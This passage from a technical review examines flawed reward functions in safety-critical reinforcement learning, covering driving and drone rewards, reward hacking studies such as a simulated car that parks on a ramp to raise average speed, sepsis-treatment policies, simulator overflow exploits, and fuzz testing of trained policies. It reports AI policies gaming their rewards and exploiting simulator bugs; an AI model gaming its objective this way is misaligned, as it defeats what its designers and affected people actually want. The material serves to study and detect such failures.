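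Penalties for delay can have the same effect. A reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 subtracts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. Before discounting, a car that waits 10 seconds behind an obstacle loses as many points as one that crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a general risk of progress rewards, because a car can lose less reward by crashing into an obstacle that blocks the road than by waiting behind it for a long time.

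The survey covers research rewards from 2021 and earlier, mostly for simulators and including one for a racing game. It does not show that any car on a public road had such a reward. The calculations also leave out discounting, which most of the training runs used. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a crash far in the future, so an engineer should calculate the returns both with and without it.

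Other pairs of trips reveal subtler faults. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the proportion of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, although the researchers would much rather use the second service for their own commutes.

### How much risk the reward accepts

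A reward function can give a crash a lower score than staying parked and still reward reckless driving, because driving decisions involve probabilities. To test for this, an engineer finds the indifference point, which is the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same average return.

Suppose a reward gives +100 for a successful trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The ordering is correct. If q is the probability of a crash, the average return from driving is

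100 × (1 − q) − 50 × q = 100 − 150q,

which equals 0 when q is two thirds. The reward favours driving until the crash probability exceeds two thirds.

Knox and colleagues convert such results into distance per crash. At the indifference point in this example, the car completes one trip for every two crashes. If each crash happens halfway along a 10-kilometre route, the car averages 10 kilometres per crash. Designers who would accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips would need a crash penalty of about 10 million points.

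In the survey, the two reward functions that had ranked the crash correctly failed this test. Even the most cautious of the nine would have approved a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

The same test can be applied to the more recent reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), which gives +25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these values alone, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked until the probability of hitting a vehicle exceeds 71 per cent, or 63 per cent for a pedestrian or cyclist. The function also rewards speed and progress, which would normally raise the accepted risk further. A safety limit outside the reward could still prevent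 such driving, so the calculation tests the reward rather than the whole system.

One practical reason to use a small crash penalty is that a beginner policy crashes often, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues respond that designers can avoid this by starting with a reasonably good policy, or by starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward then has an acceptable indifference point.

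Choosing that value is difficult because the terms have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and death is the only cost, the reward would favour driving until the risk exceeded about one death in 580,000 trips. Stakeholders can understand that figure, though they may reject it.

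### A penalty that can become a bonus

A term can be present, with a sensible name and weight, and still have the wrong sign over part of its range. Senczyszyn and colleagues give no formula for the separation penalty that they propose adding to the drone's training reward, but they do print the one that they used to evaluate obstacle avoidance:

penalty = −5 × (threshold − distance) / threshold

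The threshold is the minimum separation of 0.25 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −5 |
| 0.20 m | −1 |
| 0.25 m | 0 |
| 1 m | +15 |
| 2 m | +35 |

The formula works as intended inside the threshold, but the printed version has no cut-off, so beyond the threshold its value becomes positive and keeps rising with distance. If engineers used it unchanged in training, it would reward the drone for staying away from obstacles. A drone that hovered a metre from the nearest tree would receive 15 points at every step and might have little incentive to finish its delivery.

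Senczyszyn and colleagues may have applied the formula only inside the threshold, which would fit their description of it as a penalty. Writing the cut-off into the formula removes the doubt:

penalty = −5 × max(0, threshold − distance) / threshold

Abouelazm and colleagues give a comparable reward term for driving, which applies a penalty when the time to collision falls below a critical value and is 0 otherwise.

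Even the corrected penalty may be too weak. Suppose the drone loses 1 point for each extra time step. A direct route with 5 steps at 0.20 metres from a tree loses 5 points to the penalty, while a detour that takes 8 steps longer loses 8 points for the extra time, so the close pass still scores higher. After adding a term, engineers should therefore compare the hazardous flight with its safe alternative again.

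### Rewards that guide the learner

An untrained policy rarely completes a long trip successfully, so designers often add smaller rewards for behaviour that seems likely to help, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. The added terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes.

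Each of these habits is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a driver from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Only one, a 2018 paper by Jaritz and colleagues on a racing game, discussed the harm. The cars in the game did not take the best line through the track, partly because the reward kept them near the centre.

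The same heuristic appears in rewards that a language model wrote. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) sorts 200 generated reward functions for a racing game into common categories. One category, called "optimal path following", rewards the car for staying near the centre line, though the fastest line through a bend usually leaves the centre.

Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that reflects how promising it looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

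F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over a whole trip, the discounted extra rewards are

[γ·Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The intermediate potentials cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

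For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the target and there is no discounting, a drone that moves from 10 metres away to 8 gains 2 points, and loses them if it moves back. A simpler bonus that rewards approaching without penalising retreat would let the drone collect points indefinitely by flying in circles.

Potential-based shaping is safe only in the sense that it doesn't change which policies are best under the original reward, so it can't add a missing safety requirement. If the potential rose with distance from the nearest tree, the drone would lose points as it approached a tree and regain them as it left, however close it came. A penalty for flying too close to trees has to be part of the reward itself, where it changes how flights are ranked.

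Jiang and Song's landing reward, φ_t − φ_{t−1}, is nearly potential-based, but it lacks the discount factor γ on φ_t. With the drone study's γ of 0.99, this leaves an extra 0.01 × φ_t at every step. The distance part of φ is −100 points per metre, so the drone in effect loses 1 point per step for each metre it is from the pad, and the reward therefore favours quick, direct flights.

### Driving rewards since the survey

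Abouelazm and colleagues found several of the same weaknesses in 2024. Vehicle safety standards such as ISO 26262 don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. Many publications gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumped something slowly or hit a pedestrian at speed. Two publications penalised hard braking to improve comfort, which could discourage an emergency stop. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty that depends on severity with a continuous measure of risk, and they call for a framework to validate rewards.

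Conflicts between objectives are hard to resolve with a weighted sum, because enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) favours ranking the objectives in a hierarchy instead. But if the hierarchy were so strict that any reduction in crash risk outweighed any amount of progress, staying parked would score better than any trip, since all driving carries some risk. Designers would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

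Researchers also still use trial and error. In the 2021 survey, researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the terms or weights until the policy drove satisfactorily. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a reward of 2 for respecting traffic rules and penalties of 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations "after empirical fine-tuning".

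Knox and colleagues warn that such adjustments may suit only one learning algorithm, training length or set of roads. They accept trial and error to tune shaping terms that the designers keep separate, and when watching a policy changes the designers' view of what they want.

Readers can check a published reward function only if they can see it. Just one of the 10 publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. In the drone study, Senczyszyn and colleagues name the sources of their training reward but do not print the function, so readers cannot fully check it either.

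### Checking and building rewards without training

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes writing the reward as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, so that engineers can verify it before training. A model checker is software that searches the possible runs of a formal model for one that violates a stated requirement. If the model includes a blocked road, for example, the search could find a run in which crashing scores higher than waiting.

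The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well two reward functions agree. It is the number of trajectory pairs that the functions rank alike, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four trajectories make six pairs, so if the functions agree on five and disagree on one, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient ranges from −1, when the functions rank every pair in opposite order, to 1, when they rank every pair alike.

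Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use comparisons to build a reward in the first place. Their method, EARS, needs no trained policy and no simulator runs:

1. Two copies of a language model, one in the role of a stakeholder and the other in the role of a facilitator, discuss the task and produce a short list of measurable features. For epidemic rules, these might include the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown. They also estimate a likely range for each feature.
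2. The program invents trajectories by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. It selects a pair whose ranking is still uncertain after the earlier answers. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.
3. A person or a language model judges which trajectory is better. After many such judgements, the program fits a weight to each feature so that the reward reproduces the answers.

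In one test, the true reward for a simulated insulin pump put the patient's health first. When a language model wrote a reward directly from a realistic description of this aim, the reward had an average alignment coefficient of 0.27. With a much more detailed description, the average was only 0.21. EARS, with a language model making the comparisons, reached 0.85 from the realistic description. In one traffic task, however, EARS did worse than prompting a language model to write the reward directly.

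These results come from three repetitions of each test, and no human stakeholders took part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly judge imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. The method also depends on the list of features that the language models generate. If that list omits separation from obstacles, no number of comparisons will give that feature a weight.

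A high alignment coefficient can also hide a dangerous error. The evaluation used 500 trajectories, which make 124,750 pairs. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.95 means that about 3,100 pairs are in the wrong order, and one of them could rank a crash above a parked car. Engineers should therefore check each comparison that involves a listed hazard, even if the coefficient is high.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

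All these checks depend on what someone thought to include. A reviewer who compares a crash with a parked car learns nothing about any other kind of trip. Random sampling covers more combinations, but only of the chosen features. A model checker checks only the stated requirements, and only on runs of its model.

Skalse and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the trained boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A reviewer checking the reward function could have compared a completed race with a crash, and a fast race with a slow one, and found nothing wrong. Comparing a completed race with circling for points would have revealed the problem, but that comparison is hard to think of before seeing the boat circle.

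Better optimisation can also produce behaviour that earlier policies showed no sign of. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated running robot that researchers had studied widely before one training method taught it to cartwheel. The cartwheeling robot exceeded previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A reviewer who had written test trajectories based on the robot's earlier behaviour would probably have included various ways of running but not cartwheeling.

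## Reward failures in safety-critical control

Researchers have trained policies on faulty rewards and recorded the results, including behaviour that is hard to predict from the reward formula. All of these cases took place in simulators except one, a sepsis treatment system that learned from the records of real patients. No learned policy in these studies drove a real vehicle or set a real patient's dose.

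### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested reward hacking under controlled conditions. For each task, they wrote a flawed proxy reward for training and a second function, representing the true objective, only for scoring. The tasks were controlling automated cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

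They then made the policies more capable, mainly by enlarging the neural networks. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the drop abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
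| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | No term for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | High score, smooth flight | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No | No |
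| Riverraid | High score | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell in only one of the four cases with wrong weights, compared with four of the five with other flaws. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so these proportions don't show how often ordinary rewards fail.

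A wrong weight that looks harmless in the table can still lower the true reward with longer training. When Pan and colleagues trained the Riverraid policy for longer on the reward that underpenalised jerky movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### The car that stayed on the ramp

The clearest failure happened where cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. The policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the others. The proxy rewarded high average speed, which seems a reasonable substitute for short commutes.

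Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. This can raise the average speed even though the car's passenger never arrives. For example, with 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, the average is 20 metres per second if the car merges and all 20 drive at that speed. If it stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 24, the average is 22.8.

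Pan and colleagues found that at a certain network size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell sharply, with little warning. They call such an abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition. A team that tested only small networks and extrapolated from them would have missed this one.

Other improvements could also lower the true reward. When the policy could set a car's acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly. Engineers should therefore repeat safety tests after upgrading a sensor or an actuator, even if the reward function has not changed.

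Pan and colleagues could recognise the failure on the ramp because they measured commute time separately. They also looked for ways to detect such policies without access to the true objective, but they did not repair the reward.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from proxies that were only weakly related to the true objective. In most of the tasks, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, and reward hacking occurred anyway. The exception was average speed on the merging road, which correlated negatively with the true reward in policies trained with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later measured the same correlation on simulated human-like driving, where cars rarely stop on a ramp permanently, and found that it was positive.

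### Whose objective counts as true

The epidemic simulator used data from Austin, Texas, and let the policy raise, lower or maintain restrictions each day. The proxy reward covered infections and the severity of restrictions but omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller networks did, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low.

This was a success by the proxy's measures, but Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules could cause unrest when few people are visibly ill. No real public reacted to these rules, so their judgment depends on how they modelled the political consequences.

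The glucose case is even more debatable. The policy chose an insulin dose every five minutes, and its proxy reward measured the patient's health risk. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the lowest expected cost, taking the viewpoint of a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. Treatment by the larger networks still cost more overall.

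Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the objectives reversed. Their proxy reward prioritized the cost of insulin, and their true reward measured health risk. A policy that spends more on insulin to protect the patient is therefore close to the goal in their study but a failure in the other. Stakeholders have to agree on what the treatment is for before an engineer can tell which reward is faulty.

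### Keeping a policy close to safe behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues used the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators to test a remedy. They kept the faulty rewards but penalised the new policy for deviating from a base policy that already behaved acceptably. In traffic, the base policy imitated a model of human driving; in the glucose task, an existing insulin controller; and in the epidemic, a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies governments had used.

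The training reward at each step became

adjusted reward = proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) × (μ_new/μ_base).

Here μ_new and μ_base are how often the new and base policies take a given action in a given state. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² is the overall difference between the two sets of frequencies, as in the bound described earlier. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so for a parked car the ratio μ_new/μ_base is very large and the penalty is severe. A separate network estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

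The table gives the median true return from five training runs. Values closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

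Training on the proxy alone produced a policy much worse than the base policy in all three tasks. Adding the penalty produced a policy better than the base policy in each task. In traffic and glucose control, the penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have achieved. In the epidemic task, it achieved only about 11 per cent, perhaps because the best strategies differ greatly from anything in the base policy.

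The size of the collapses may not be typical, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training to make sure that reward hacking would occur without the penalty.

They also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which designers of a real system do not have. In traffic, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength left the true return at −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Their theory gives a formula for the strength, λ, but it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer would have to estimate.

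A common alternative penalises differences between the actions the two policies would choose in the same state. In the glucose task, this did slightly worse than the base policy. If a policy gives a little less insulin than the base policy at every step, each decision looks almost normal, but the shortfall accumulates and the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often the policies reach each blood sugar level reveals the difference.

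### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Pan and colleagues had also used a trusted policy, but as a standard for detecting bad ones. They gave each detector a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably, to use as a reference for identifying problematic policies in a mixed collection. The detectors ran each unknown policy, compared its actions with those the trusted policy would choose in the same states, and treated large differences as suspicious.

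Each detector's score is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Across five tasks, the three detectors with published scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 on at least one task. For the reward that led cars to stop on the ramp, the scores were 53, 55 and 71 per cent.

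A project that relied on one of these detectors could therefore approve a dangerous policy. The glucose result suggests that a detector might do better if it compared the situations policies reach as well as the actions they take, although neither team tested this.

### A sepsis policy rewarded for survival

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) by giving fluids through a vein, then adding vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) if fluids are not enough. But it is becoming clear that one target does not suit every patient, and doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

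In 2018, a team led by researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes its design. The policy learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, with each record divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor for septic shock.

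The training reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died. It contained no term for blood pressure or for the doses. Compared with the doctors in the records, the policy recommended less fluid, and it recommended vasopressors for more patients, mostly at low doses.

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the Artificial Intelligence Clinician in early 2019, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered it point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The dispute concerns the reward, the data and the evaluation, and a problem in each would need a different fix.

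On the reward, Jeter and colleagues argued that treatment should also pursue short-term goals, above all avoiding dangerously low blood pressure. They objected that the policy recommended vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. Treatments that improve short-term measurements can lower long-term survival. Komorowski and colleagues also cited a new trial in which early vasopressors improved the control of shock, but conceded that the policy might have learned some incorrect decisions.

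A policy can learn something dangerous from patient records even if its reward favours survival. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, trained policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients with a reward for survival. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records included no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm estimated that an option doctors rarely tried might work better.

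Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by limiting the AI Clinician to decisions that doctors made fairly often. But in 237 of the 750 states, at most 5 per cent of doctors had taken the recommended action, so the evidence for it may come from few patients.

Records can also omit what a doctor sees at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost invisibly, such as by evaporation from the skin. Hospital computers cannot record this loss, and a system without this information may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly swollen from excess fluid.

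How researchers summarise the records is another source of error. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy on them, then repeated the clustering from four different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, although the patients and the reward were the same.

**The evaluation.** Nobody could ethically give patients the recommended doses just to see who survived, so the researchers estimated the policy's value from old records. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the recommendations. For one patient, the weight is

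w = [p_new(a_1)/p_doctor(a_1)] × [p_new(a_2)/p_doctor(a_2)] × …

where p_new and p_doctor are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose the treatment that the patient actually received in each block. If the new policy always recommends one exact treatment, a single disagreement makes the patient's weight zero.

If doctors and the policy agreed half the time, independently in each block, a patient with 13 blocks, the average in Gottesman and colleagues' dataset, would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of matching the policy in every block. Only about two patients in the whole dataset would then count.

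Jeter and colleagues used such a method to evaluate a policy that never gives drugs, and it usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the calculation discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that this bias does not explain the AI Clinician's high score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors do.

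That is a good answer to the criticism that the AI Clinician only learned to withhold treatment. But it also means that the method can rate an absurd policy above real doctors, and the original evidence for the AI Clinician came from this kind of method. In Gottesman and colleagues' own work, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors with one estimator, but not with another that did not use a model of the patients. A purely model-based estimate was so optimistic that it implied no deaths and less than half the usual time in intensive care.

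The survival reward is therefore easier to defend than the data or the evaluation. Changing the reward would not show what happens to very sick patients without treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use and needed clinical trials.

### Adding penalties for hazardous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including three of the AI Clinician's original developers, later tested the system against specific hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, then looked for them at 984,269 decision points in patient records.

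| Hazardous decision | Decision points with the patient in this condition | How often doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are low | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose when the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

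Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough indication of how much fluid the patient has.

The original policy made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, with low central venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision in the records and trained a new policy. They chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error.

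Across all the decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original policy recommended 20,079, and the new one recommended 18,929. Festor and colleagues describe the last figure as a 12 per cent reduction from the doctors' total, but the penalties removed less than 6 per cent of the original policy's hazardous recommendations.

Festor and colleagues still provide stronger evidence for repeated testing than the delivery-drone study does, because they measured the hazards again after retraining. Their results also show that adding the missing reward term does not guarantee a fix. One possible reason for the small effect is that the policy distinguishes only 750 patient states. If patients with safe and dangerously low blood pressure share a state, the policy must recommend the same doses for both, however large the penalty.

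The hazard definitions may also include some reasonable decisions. In more than half the cases of low blood pressure, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

Festor and colleagues report that performance barely dropped. The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but the 90 includes the penalties, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The estimates may also be unreliable. If survival earns 100 points, as it did for Gottesman and colleagues, a value of 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survives, which is hard to believe for such a dangerous disease.

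### An aircraft stopped by an arithmetic error

A reward can also fail because the simulator produces the wrong numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a case from 1997 in which Feldt was looking for ways to control the braking of aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the system slows it by applying pressure to the drums.

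Feldt used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. An evolutionary program tests a population of candidate designs, keeps those with the best scores and varies them to make the next generation. Like reinforcement learning, it optimises for the score, whether or not the design would work outside the simulator.

The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced designs with nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These designs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

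For example, a counter that stores whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 records 65,536 as 0. If the program stored force this way, a force of 65,536 would incur no penalty for stress, even if the designer doubled the penalty. The designer would have to fix the force calculation, for instance by using a larger number format or stopping the run when a value exceeds its limit.

Reinforcement learning can exploit simulator errors in the same way. Pan and colleagues trained Riverraid policies with a reward for surviving without shooting. Some of these policies learned to trigger a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they collected reward without flying anywhere.

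### Matching the test to the fault

| Case | Setting | Type of fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on the ramp | Simulated | Misleading proxy | Separate measurement of commute time at several network sizes |
| Too many lane changes | Simulated | Wrong weight | Scoring with the intended weights at several network sizes |
| Early epidemic restrictions | Simulated | Missing attribute | Scoring with political cost included |
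| Insulin dosing | Simulated | Misleading proxy | Separate measurement of cost (Pan and colleagues) or health (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
| Hazardous sepsis doses | Real patient records, no treatment | Missing attribute, possibly with faults in the data | Comparison with hazards that experts had defined |
| Aircraft braking | Simulated, evolutionary search | Simulator exploit | Results that were too good, too soon |
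| Halted plane in Riverraid | Simulated | Simulator exploit | Examination of the policy's behaviour |

Comparing the reward with the list of hazards can reveal a missing attribute before training, but wrong weights are harder to judge without training a policy. Pan and colleagues tested four rewards with wrong weights. Three did no harm as the networks grew, but one of those three did harm after longer training. Engineers therefore need to test a reward's weights with networks of different sizes and at several stages of training.

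Reviewing the reward formula would not have revealed the aircraft fault, because penalising stress was correct. Unexpectedly good results need at least as much checking as poor ones. An engineer could have found this fault by recording the largest force in each run before the program stored it, or by rerunning the best designs in a second simulator.

Detecting a misleading proxy requires measuring the outcome it replaced. Pan and colleagues could measure commute time because they had written the true reward themselves. Engineers who measured only average speed would have seen the score improve, and would have had to notice the car parked on the ramp to detect the failure.

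## Searching a trained policy for failures

Measuring commute time exposes the car parked on the ramp only if someone tests the policy in traffic where it parks. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible situations, so they have to choose which ones to try. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) varied 63 settings in the CARLA driving simulator, including the positions of other vehicles. Even with only two values per setting, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Their computer ran roughly 2,400 tests in 12 hours, and at that rate running every combination would take about five trillion years.

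### Test cases, oracles and valid tests

A test case fixes everything about a run except what the policy does. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a pair:

x = (s_0, key)

Here s_0 is the starting state and the key is a number that determines every random event in the simulator, such as a gust of wind. If the policy always takes its most likely action, the same test case produces the same run every time, so engineers can replay and study a failure. Other methods disturb the policy throughout the run, so their test case is a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step.

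The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passes or fails. For the delivery drone, one oracle could report a failure whenever the drone comes within 0.25 metres of a tree, and another whenever it does not arrive. Kang and colleagues combine two such rules in CARLA, counting a run as a crash if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that waits too long behind an obstacle therefore counts the same as one that hits it.

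A failed test reveals a fault in the policy only if a better policy could have passed. A drone that starts 10 centimetres from a tree, flying towards it at full speed, will crash whatever the policy does. A test is valid, or solvable, if some sequence of actions passes it.

Testers can't try every sequence of actions to find out whether a failed test is solvable, so they usually run other policies on it. If one of them passes, the test is solvable. Betten and colleagues did this for four simplified Atari games, using 15 strong policies per game and failures found by a search program called MDPFuzz. They confirmed that 89 per cent of the failed tests were solvable in one game, but only 38 per cent in another. Another policy might pass some of the rest, but they suspect that many are impossible. Counting failures without checking them can therefore make a policy look much worse than it is.

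The check can also hide real failures. If the second policy learned from the same faulty reward, it may pass just as close to the tree, and testers will discard the test as invalid. To check for reward faults, testers need to compare the policy with a conventional controller, a human pilot, or a second policy trained on a different reward.

### Random tests and grids

In random testing, a program draws each setting at random from its range, runs the policy and applies the oracle. This needs no preparation and no knowledge of the policy. If a fraction p of all test cases fail, the first failure takes 1/p tests on average. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the policy failed 226 of 100,000 random tests. At that rate, the first failure should take about 442 tests on average, and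 it took an average of 492 over 20 searches.

Random testing works well when the simulator is fast and failures are not extremely rare. If the program samples each condition as often as it occurs in use, the results can also be used to estimate the failure rate, unlike those of a targeted search.

Testers using a perturbation grid choose a few values for each setting and run every combination. Senczyszyn and colleagues used a small grid of five wind speeds and found that the drone's success rate fell sharply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s. Grids suit two or three settings that engineers already suspect of causing failures, especially when they want to know where a policy starts to fail. With five values per setting, three settings make 125 conditions, but ten make almost 10 million. Testers can run fewer conditions by using a covering array, which includes every pair of values from different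 settings but not every full combination.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a standard way to test ordinary software, in which a program feeds the software large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Pang, Yuan and Wang adapted it to trained policies in *MDPFuzz* (2021). Their method works as follows:

1. Run the policy from a set of starting states, called seeds, and record the return of each run.
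2. Select a seed, favouring those whose return changes a lot after a small alteration.
3. Alter the seed slightly and run the policy from the new start.
4. Save the run if it fails. Keep the new start as a seed if it lowered the return, or if the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
5. Repeat until the time runs out.

MDPFuzz judges whether a sequence is unfamiliar using a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical model of the states visited in earlier runs. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues repeated the MDPFuzz experiments and found that a version without this model usually performed better. Lin and colleagues switched the model off for a simulated humanoid robot because analysing each test case with it took about 553 seconds.

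Fuzzing works well when failures lie close together, because a small change to a starting state that led to failure will often produce another failure. For the same reason, it can report thousands of versions of one fault.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search avoids this repetition by grouping runs into cells according to what happened in each run, and keeping only the worst run in each cell. For the drone, the cells could combine the wind speed with the side on which the drone passes the tree. In each cell, the program stores the flight that came closest to the trunk. It then alters the test cases that produced the stored flights and runs the policy again. It stores a new flight if the cell is empty or if the new flight came closer to the trunk than the one already there. Engineers get a collection of different failures, which is more useful when they want to know how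 many kinds of fault a policy has.

Betten and colleagues used such an archive to build test suites that are hard for many policies. They score a test's difficulty as the proportion of policies that fail it, so a test that 12 of 15 policies fail scores 0.8. A test that every policy fails may be unsolvable, so it scores 0 and the program never selects it.

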